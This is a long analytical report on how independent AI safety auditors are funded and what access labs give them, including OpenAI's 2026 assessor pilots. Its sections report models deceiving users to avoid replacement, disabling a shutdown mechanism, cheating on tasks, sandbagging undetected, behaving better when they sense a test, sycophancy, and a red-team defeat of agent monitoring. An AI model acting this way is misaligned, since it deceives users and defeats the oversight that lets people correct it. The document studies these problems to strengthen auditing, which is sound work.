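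Transluce has a milder version of the same problem. According to its fundraising appeal, earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding, and it hoped to build this into a sustainable business, with donations subsidising public service work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab were among the users of its Docent tool, but Transluce received nothing from AI developers in 2025, so its sales income that year presumably came from other customers.

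Goodfire's ownership is more awkward. Anthropic invested in its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became an assessor at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 rule against financial control covers only control by the developer under assessment. The rule would therefore not prevent a competitor from controlling an auditor, though Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still held it. The announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

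The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter custom for their guideline panels, where someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss the affected recommendations but cannot vote on them. By that standard, Goodfire could advise on OpenAI's training but should not publicly judge it. Goodfire now mostly advises OpenAI's own researchers, so the stake probably matters less than it would for METR or Apollo.

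### Government budgets

Governments can spend much more than the charities. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute also helps fund METR. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has a small contract with METR for help assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Transluce has also worked for the office as a contractor.

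Government funding makes auditors financially independent of the labs but exposes them to political pressure. A new government can cut the budget or change what the testers look for. It may also want its own country's labs to beat foreign rivals, and so be reluctant to publish bad news about them. In the United States, Curi found that the White House preferred the industry to police itself and that few people expected swift action from Washington. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing safety groups were too close to the top companies, so any new federal money might well go to other organizations.

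### Insurers, customers and shareholders

Some of the people who would lose money if an AI system failed could pay for an audit or insist on one. Kahn describes several ways Brundage thinks this could happen. A large business might demand an audit before building a lab's model into its operations. An insurer might refuse to cover that business, or the lab, without one. Investors might want to know about hidden dangers before putting money into a lab, and a publicly traded lab that hadn't hired auditors could face lawsuits if something went wrong and its share price fell.

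Of the possible funders, insurers have the best reason to want accurate audits. If an audit is too lenient, the insurer pays claims it did not expect, and if it is too harsh, the insurer charges too much and loses the customer. One specialist company, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. Brundage says the company sees audits as a useful way to check compliance with the standards it is writing. That also gives it a commercial interest in audits becoming common. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board.

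An insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover, so it has good reason to find out whether a model will delete a client's files. But a disaster large enough to bankrupt every insurer would hardly affect the price of a policy, and much of the current work on frontier models is about disasters on that scale.

Customers also tend to ask narrower questions. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and omit measures such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A bank would want to know about those vulnerabilities, but it would probably not pay to find out what a lab's unreleased models do inside the lab.

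### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Arguments about who should pay for audits usually rest on plausible assumptions about incentives. The best experimental evidence comes from a study of environmental auditing in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid.

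The economists worked with the state regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants and picked about half at random for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of these plants, without warning the auditors which ones. In the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The plants not picked for the new system kept hiring their own auditors.

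Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

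This is strong evidence that an auditor's terms of employment can change what it reports, but weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. The central pool might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, so a lab that copied only the pool might not get the same result.

The basic mechanism carries over to AI because in both cases the audited company can choose whom to rehire, and the auditor knows it. Repeat measurements might even work better for AI in one way. Smoke is gone by the time the second technician arrives, but a lab can keep a checkpoint so that another team can run the same test on the same version of the model.

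The comparison with Gujarat is weaker in other respects. Auditors there measured known pollutants against legal limits, but no such limit exists for deception by a model, and two competent teams may disagree about what they saw. The state could also compel plants to take part and punish the worst of them. Most AI audits are voluntary, so a lab that disliked its assigned auditor could refuse access. METR and Transluce also differ from the Gujarat firms, since both have turned down lab fees and have reputations to lose. They risk losing access more than losing income, and a central pool of money would not fix that.

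Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. If only three organisations can investigate a training run properly, choosing among them by lottery changes little, and it may assign an expert in models' hidden aims to examine computer security.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Under a system modeled on the Gujarat design, labs could pay for audits without hiring the auditors. Each lab would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or its spending on computing power. An independent body would choose an auditor for each job, pay a fee fixed in advance, and set aside some of the money for a second team to check a sample of the work. Auditors would then lose no income by writing a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be confident of their income even after unflattering findings but does not say how to fund them, and this system would meet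 that requirement.

The American law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board made listed companies fund it through fees based largely on their market value. The companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage wants a similar body for AI, which could pay better than the government does to attract talented people, and could impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Those powers would punish careless work, but labs would still hire and pay their auditors.

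Assigning auditors goes further, but has proved harder to enact. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Many of those securities received top ratings and then collapsed. In 2010 the US Senate backed a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put it into practice.

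AI companies have pooled money at least once. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund to support independent research, including on ways to evaluate models. The fund makes grants but gives recipients no right to enter a lab. Tallinn and Schmidt were among the philanthropists, so such a pool would not resolve Bak-Coleman's objection either.

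The main difficulty is deciding who would run the fund. If the labs controlled it, they could jointly cut off money to an auditor that criticized them, rather than only doing so individually. A government agency could force the labs to pay but would be subject to political pressure. An independent board with members from insurers, customers and universities might do better, if labs could veto an assignment only for a security problem or a conflict of interest.

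The labs could try this before any law required it. They could pay for several years in advance, so that none could withdraw its share after a bad report, and agree beforehand on the access an assigned auditor would receive. Agreeing on access may be harder for them. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI approve each assessor and decide on each request for further access. An auditor paid from a neutral fund would still have to work within those terms.

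## Studies that former staff make with public access

Former employees do not need a lab's permission to test its public products, as long as they follow the terms of use and reveal nothing confidential. Steven Adler tested ChatGPT this way in 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, so his three studies are more useful as examples of the method than as evidence about today's chatbots.

### How to test a public model

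A chatbot's answers are partly random, so one alarming answer may be a fluke. A tester therefore sends the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts the bad answers. The tester then changes one condition, such as the model version or a sentence in the scenario, and counts again. If everything else stayed the same, a clear difference between the counts probably comes from that change. People or a second model grade the answers against written rules. If the tester publishes the prompts, answers and rules, other people can repeat the test by paying for the queries.

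SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran a comparison of this kind in April 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that SplxAI gave the new model the same prompts it had used to set up the older GPT-4o as a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules. Across more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

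The test changed only the model and kept instructions that came from work on GPT-4o, so part of the gap may reflect a poor fit between the old instructions and the new model. SplxAI's researchers got better results when they wrote a new prompt using OpenAI's advice, though this took them four or five hours. The original comparison is still more useful for a business that upgrades the model without changing its instructions.

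### What 30 bad answers in 100 trials show

Suppose a tester runs one scenario 100 times and gets 30 bad answers. The usual 95% margin of error depends on the observed share, p, and the number of trials, n:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.09

The model's true rate in this scenario is therefore probably between 21% and 39%. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a fluke but too rough for fine comparisons. If the tester changes one sentence and gets 20 bad answers in another 100 trials, the difference is 10 points, but its margin of error is about 12, so chance could explain it. With 400 trials of each version, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, and the same difference would be convincing.

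Even a tester who sees no bad answers in 100 trials can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A 3% failure rate would be serious in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The formula accounts only for random variation, and it assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the tester wrote ten versions of the scenario and ran each ten times, and three versions always produced the bad answer while the other seven never did. The total would again be 30 in 100. But the tester would have sampled only ten wordings, so the margin for wordings in general would be nearly 30 points. More runs of the same ten wordings would not reduce it.

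Grading also adds error. If the grader wrongly marks 10% of good answers as bad and misses 10% of the bad ones, an observed rate of 30% bad answers corresponds to a true rate of 25%. A tester can estimate these errors by having people check a sample of the grades.

The 30% rate applies once someone has set up the scenario, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If one real conversation in 10,000 resembled the scenario, the behaviour would appear in about three conversations in 100,000; if one in 100 did, it would appear in about three in 1,000. Only the lab has the records to tell which is closer.

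### Whether ChatGPT would protect itself at a user's expense

Adler published his best-known experiment, "Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?", on 11 June 2025. He told GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to play "ScubaGPT", software that divers might rely on for their safety. The model could either replace itself with safer software or stay in place and let the user believe it had been replaced.

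Zeff (2025) reports in *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* that GPT-4o kept itself in place 72% of the time, averaged across several versions of the test. OpenAI gave Zeff no comment. Adler did not find the same behaviour in o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

Results varied a lot between scenarios. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes Adler as writing that in some simulations the model was willing to shut itself down "as you'd hope". The 72% average depends on which scenarios Adler chose to write and would change with a different set. The more robust finding is that GPT-4o sometimes chose to deceive a user about a safety matter, and that the framing greatly affected how often it did so.

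Adler also acknowledged that ChatGPT may have recognised the ScubaGPT scenario as a test, which could make the results less worrying. When he showed it the scenario and asked whether it was a test, it said yes roughly 100% of the time. But the question is leading, and a model might give the same answer about many real conversations. A tester would need to ask about those too before concluding that the model had recognised the test.

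It is also unclear how much the behaviour reflects self-preservation. GPT-4o was playing a character, and may have been imitating the many stories in which a computer resists being switched off. Researchers could check by asking the model to replace some other program with a safer one. If it faked that replacement just as often, the cause would be something more ordinary than self-preservation, such as a habit of falsely claiming to have finished a task.

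Quanta Magazine (2026) makes a broader criticism of such tests. It describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email saying it would be shut down because the company had lost interest in that goal. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from a test of this kind that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The more a scenario steers a model towards one answer, the less that answer reveals about what the model would do otherwise.

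Results from later models are mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team found that such scheming almost vanished when the prompts stopped stressing the model's goal. It also reported that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who say they used no such language, saw Gemini 3 Flash disable another AI model's shutdown mechanism. The objection about leading prompts therefore has merit, but it does not explain all the evidence.

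### Whether OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT's flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear to win their approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made this much worse, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company also admitted that none of its checks before release had tracked sycophancy.

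Adler's job had been to do similar checks. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May 2025, he described tests his old team had built, including one for whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code. He then tested the repaired model for sycophancy. He called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave".

By then, OpenAI had already announced its remedies in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback, and offer people more control over how ChatGPT behaved. That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compared the company's statements with its actions. Most of the promised changes were to training, so outsiders could see only their effects.

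A claim that sycophancy has been fixed is hard to test because sycophancy has no single agreed measure. The public benchmark *syco-bench* uses four tests: whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, prefers ideas it thinks are the user's, and plays along with delusions. Models differ substantially on each test, but results on one test are only weakly related to results on the others. A model could therefore pass a check for flattery and still encourage a delusion. A crude test can also reward a bad fix, such as making a model contradict everyone so that it never appears to flatter.

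OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, which was right for users but made the problem harder to study. Outsiders could test its replacement, but they could no longer run the same prompts on both versions. Anyone repeating a public test needs the lab to keep the model available.

### The conversation that fed a delusion

Adler examined a single real conversation in his third study. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that the conversation exceeded a million words over 300 hours and that Brooks gave up the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

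Adler obtained the transcript from Brooks and ran part of it through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI and MIT had developed these classifiers to study users' emotional wellbeing and released them publicly. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

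The sample is large enough to describe this conversation, but it cannot show how common such conversations are, because Adler chose a case that had gone badly. Some agreement is normal in any long chat, so interpreting the 85% requires the same figure for long conversations that did no harm. The study's strongest finding is that OpenAI already had tools that reacted strongly to this transcript, though the transcript cannot show whether the company was running them on live conversations at the time.

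Adler also found that, late in the conversation, ChatGPT falsely told Brooks it would report the exchange to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing so. Such a promise can do harm, because someone who thinks the company has been alerted may stop looking for help.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Adler responded the next day with an opinion article in the New York Times. In an earlier post, quoted by Santa Clara University, he warned that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". That is a reason to want outside checks, but it does not mean OpenAI's figure is wrong.

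At least one later study gives OpenAI some support. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down. With an invented user, researchers can put every model through a similar conversation, which they can't do with the Brooks transcript. But nobody wrote Brooks's side of the conversation for a test, so his case avoids the main objection to the ScubaGPT study.

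### What outsiders cannot see

Public tests can detect a fault without explaining it. OpenAI traced the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. An outsider might have guessed this but could not have established it by prompting the finished model, because only the company could compare the model with and without the new signal.

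Outsiders can study the agents that a lab runs internally only if those agents leave traces in public. In one 2026 case, OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki, where outside researchers found evidence that OpenAI staff had probably noticed and shut the agents down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose the episode. The researchers could only guess from the public record what the staff knew and when.

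Adler has also written about OpenAI's handling of such incidents. The Roots of Progress Institute's page *Steven Adler* lists his essay "OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered". Work like this can help inside investigators decide what to ask, even when its author has no way to answer the questions.

### What inside experience added

Little in these studies required a former employee. SplxAI and the two universities ran comparable tests without an ex-OpenAI author in the lead, and the classifiers that Adler used were public. His experience seems to have helped more with choosing what to test and with noticing when OpenAI departed from its own plans. He told Fortune (2025) that the sycophantic behaviour went against the company's stated goals for its models. When OpenAI dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models (versions adapted by further training), he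 said on X that the company should be clearer about having done so. Someone who used to run the tests is more likely to compare the old and new documents, although anyone could have done it.

His name also probably brought the studies more readers, because reporters presented each one as the work of a former OpenAI researcher. That is no reason to think the studies were better designed.

Former staff also cannot always rely on what they learned inside a lab. Adler had good reason to think that ChatGPT could not report a conversation to OpenAI. But Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's claims to have done this were so convincing that Adler began to doubt his own expertise. He had left OpenAI only months before the conversation, but he still had to ask the company whether the product had changed.

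## How auditors get inside the labs

Auditors who want more access to a model than customers get have to obtain it from the lab. The lab can give them a version with reduced safeguards, the model's hidden reasoning, earlier versions, and training records, and it can let them talk to the people who built the model. The disputes over access in late 2026 were largely about how much of this OpenAI would provide.

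### What each depth of access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor with access only to the public product can partly check a lab's claim that its model does not secretly work against the people in charge of it. The auditor can put the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave and count how often it does. A high count disproves the claim for that product, but a low count is harder to interpret because the model may have behaved well or a separate filter may have blocked its bad answers.

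Testing a version with lowered safeguards helps separate those explanations. Some labs make "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. OpenAI has let outside specialists in computer security and biology test models both with and without safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. Testing without safeguards shows how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed them. It may also expose a tendency to deceive that safety training has suppressed but not removed, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). But the public does not use the helpful-only version, so an auditor needs access to both versions to learn what the safeguards achieve.

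The raw chain of thought gives evidence about why a model acted as it did. If the model fails a task, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the instructions or failed on purpose. Monitoring programs also catch more bad behaviour when they can read an agent's reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR finding that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average with access to the reasoning and 52% without it.

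Auditors who can read a model's reasoning must still decide how to score what they find. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

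A model may also leave things out of its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests without alerting the monitors built to catch this. To see more than the written reasoning, an auditor needs access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces an answer. Researchers search these for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". These methods are new, and a pattern that corresponds to an idea in one setting may correspond to something else in another, so activations work best as a check on other evidence.

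Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared. During one stretch of training meant to make OpenAI's o3 more capable, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An auditor with only the final version would have seen the high figure but had no reason to connect it with that training. A bad tendency can also grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its plans in innocent terms. An earlier checkpoint may then hold the only visible evidence.

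Training records can explain the cause. They include the tasks the model practised on, the rules for rewarding it, and the changes researchers made during training. Anthropic has reported that in 8% of training episodes, a technical error made a model's rewards depend partly on what it wrote in its private scratchpad. Such rewards can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its scratchpad. Someone who tested only the finished model might then be reassured by a clean chain of thought.

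An auditor inside the company can also attack its live safeguards. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one setting mislabelled an agent's traffic and made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

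Staff can tell auditors which rules people skip and which systems nobody has tested, little of which is in the documents. An interview is weak evidence on its own, since employees may be mistaken or guarded, but it can help an auditor decide which record to ask for next.

### Why testing the finished model falls short

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a lab could start running without permission or tamper with its successor's training long before its own release.

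How dangerous a model is also depends on the company's procedures. A model that is fairly safe in a lab that watches all its agents may be risky in one that does not. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The overall figure could be accurate and still be a poor measure of safety, because the gap was in one of the worst places to have one. Auditors could not have found that gap by questioning the model.

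METR faced the same limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in ways that were fairly easy to see, and OpenAI had noticed similar incidents and told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that an auditor needs deep access to the lab's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better.

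### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. It threatens any audit that relies on tests, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detected a test. By May 2026, companies had reported that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark included speculation that they might be in a test.

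To find out whether o3 behaves differently when it notices a test, Apollo and OpenAI edited its reasoning partway through a task. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. Ordinary tests of o3 therefore probably made it look better than it was. An outsider with normal access could not have run the experiment, since customers cannot edit a model's reasoning.

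Some models seem to recognise tests without saying so in writing. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Using another technique, which translates activations into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had said nothing. The two techniques may detect different things, so neither figure is a precise rate. Both suggest that an auditor who reads only the chain of thought would miss most evaluation awareness.

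Labs can partly counteract this by "steering", or weakening the internal patterns linked to tests so that the model treats the situation as real. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview this way and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Some of the increase could be a side effect of interfering with the model, although the o3 experiment also suggests that models misbehave more when they don't think they are being tested. Apollo, which wrote its proposal with AVERI, wants outside evaluators to have the same steering tools as the lab's own staff.

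Auditors can also look for misbehaviour in records of real use, which may be a better way around the problem. An agent doing routine work on a company's code has less reason to suspect a test, and an auditor can search thousands of such sessions. Only the lab has those records, which is one of the best arguments for letting auditors in.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on auditors' access. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At AAL-2, they get more time, more non-public material and more contact with staff, so they can check what the company tells them. At AAL-3, they would have very deep access and work almost continuously. AAL-4 is meant to give reliable results even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. That level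 of assurance might be needed to enforce a treaty between rival states.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two highest levels would need technical tools that do not yet exist in usable form. This order is sensible, but AAL-1 offers little protection against a lab that leaves something out. An auditor who sees only what the company provides can judge whether that evidence supports the company's claim, but cannot easily tell whether contrary evidence exists.

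### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic was the first lab to publicly promise employee-level access. Dario Amodei wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support for the idea. Later that month, labs including Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a vaguer pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

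Nobody had settled what an employee's access meant. Employees at a lab have different levels of access, and an assessor with a junior salesperson's permissions would learn very little. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessor should see what the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. If the assessor asks for more, the lab should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described similar access, with evaluators able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees.

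OpenAI published its own aims for outside safety assessments on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases at every stage, from training to public release. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether teams had kept to the conditions they set themselves, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also test the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, with partial knowledge of how those safeguards worked. OpenAI also said assessors should have enough access to challenge its assumptions and find risks it had missed.

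When OpenAI announced its first assessors on 16 November, it presented the programme as fulfilling its White House commitments. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He still welcomed the pilots because OpenAI was not required to run them. Transluce, one of the four assessors, said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

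### The four OpenAI pilots

The table compares the terms as they stood in November 2026. "None found" means that no public figure or rule turned up.

| Assessor | Duration | Staff | Question | Material available | Who decides on further access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Six | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | OpenAI, for staff outside an approved list; no wider rule found |
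| METR | None found | None found | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and of monitoring records from that run | METR sets priorities within agreed limits; no rule found for going beyond them |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | None found; OpenAI approves each person | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI |
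| Goodfire | None found | None found | Can analysis of a model's internals help to monitor and debug training? | Model internals | None found |

On paper, METR's pilot with OpenAI gives auditors the deepest access. METR can choose what to search for and design its own experiments, which suits an inquiry into failures that OpenAI itself missed. The pilot covers only one training run, the largest, which makes sense for a first attempt, but METR will not be able to say whether smaller runs had the same problems. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

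Transluce will check OpenAI's tests, not its training. Anthropic's study of an experimental model nicknamed Hacker-Opus showed why this is needed. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, yet the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's tests miss similar behavior, Transluce may be able to discover this by comparing the test results with transcripts of what the models did. Six weeks is a short time for that work, and Transluce and OpenAI plan broader and deeper access for the fuller assessment in early 2027.

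The pilots seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo and METR will see training material that few outsiders have ever seen, but only selected portions, and OpenAI does much of the selecting.

Assessors differ most obviously from real employees in their contact with staff. Apollo's assessors can talk to people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive, NPR reported. An employee worried about a training run would presumably hesitate to start a conversation that management would hear about. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale also complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, where colleagues discuss their work.

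Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the programme on X. She wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. These are fair points about the depth of access, but Von Arx objected mainly to its narrowness. An assessor who sees a few sensitive systems in great detail may still have no way of learning about a problem elsewhere.

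### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot tests four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, in line:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

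The four claims need different evidence. Apollo can check the training claim by looking for tasks that rewarded a model for getting around its controls. It can run its own tests of the second claim, though a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs records of what OpenAI's agents have done for its staff. To check that subversive reasoning would be detectable, it has to find out whether the monitors would notice such reasoning.

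If a model can plan without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use means much less, because OpenAI might have missed the attempts. Apollo therefore needs to know how well such planning can be detected before it can say much about what happened inside the company.

The first three claims are all negative, so they are easier to disprove than to confirm. A single training task that rewarded subversion would disprove the first, but Apollo would need to examine a great many tasks to support it. If it checked 1,000 at random and found nothing wrong, up to about 0.3% of all the tasks could still be bad, by the same reasoning that applies to repeated chatbot tests. That would be 300 tasks in a training run of 100,000. The estimate applies only to the part of training that was sampled, so if Apollo could look at just one stage, it could not extend the result to the others,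 however many tasks it read.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

By 4 December 2026, Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said that in OpenAI's view the job extended only to "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes, Apollo said this might leave it unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Nightingale's researchers had the same worry.

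OpenAI's description of the pilot sounds much broader. The company said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, computing resources and help from staff. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI was listing the kinds of material Apollo would receive, while Meinke was talking about how much of the training the material covered.

The original terms made such a disagreement possible. For the first stage, OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, without saying publicly who would decide what was relevant. Apollo Research had announced "scoped rules of access" and had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting a limited pilot. It is unclear from the public statements whether OpenAI then withdrew something it had agreed to or the two sides had interpreted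 the terms differently.

Apollo has the better argument on the substance. The first claim covers training as a whole, and the third covers everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company. Nobody can confirm either from one part of one model's training. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a four-month pilot should start small, but then it should also narrow the claims. A finding that one stage of training contained no incentive for subversion would be modest and useful, but presenting the same evidence under the heading "Training did not incentivize subversion" would be misleading.

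Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions for the assessors unacceptable. They know what an OpenAI employee can normally see, so they are well placed to compare the pilots with Altman's promise, though people whom OpenAI has recently dismissed may also be inclined to judge it harshly. In October, before OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak and colleagues had written that safety required staff to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways with each other and with third parties", and a list of approved contacts falls far short of that.

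Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work, which proved useful in the dispute. Outsiders learned of the problem within weeks of the announcement. Without that right, they might have learned of it only from the final report, or not at all.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have delivered

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).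 Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This is almost the reverse of the rule for Apollo at OpenAI, where conversations with anyone not on the list have to go through the company.

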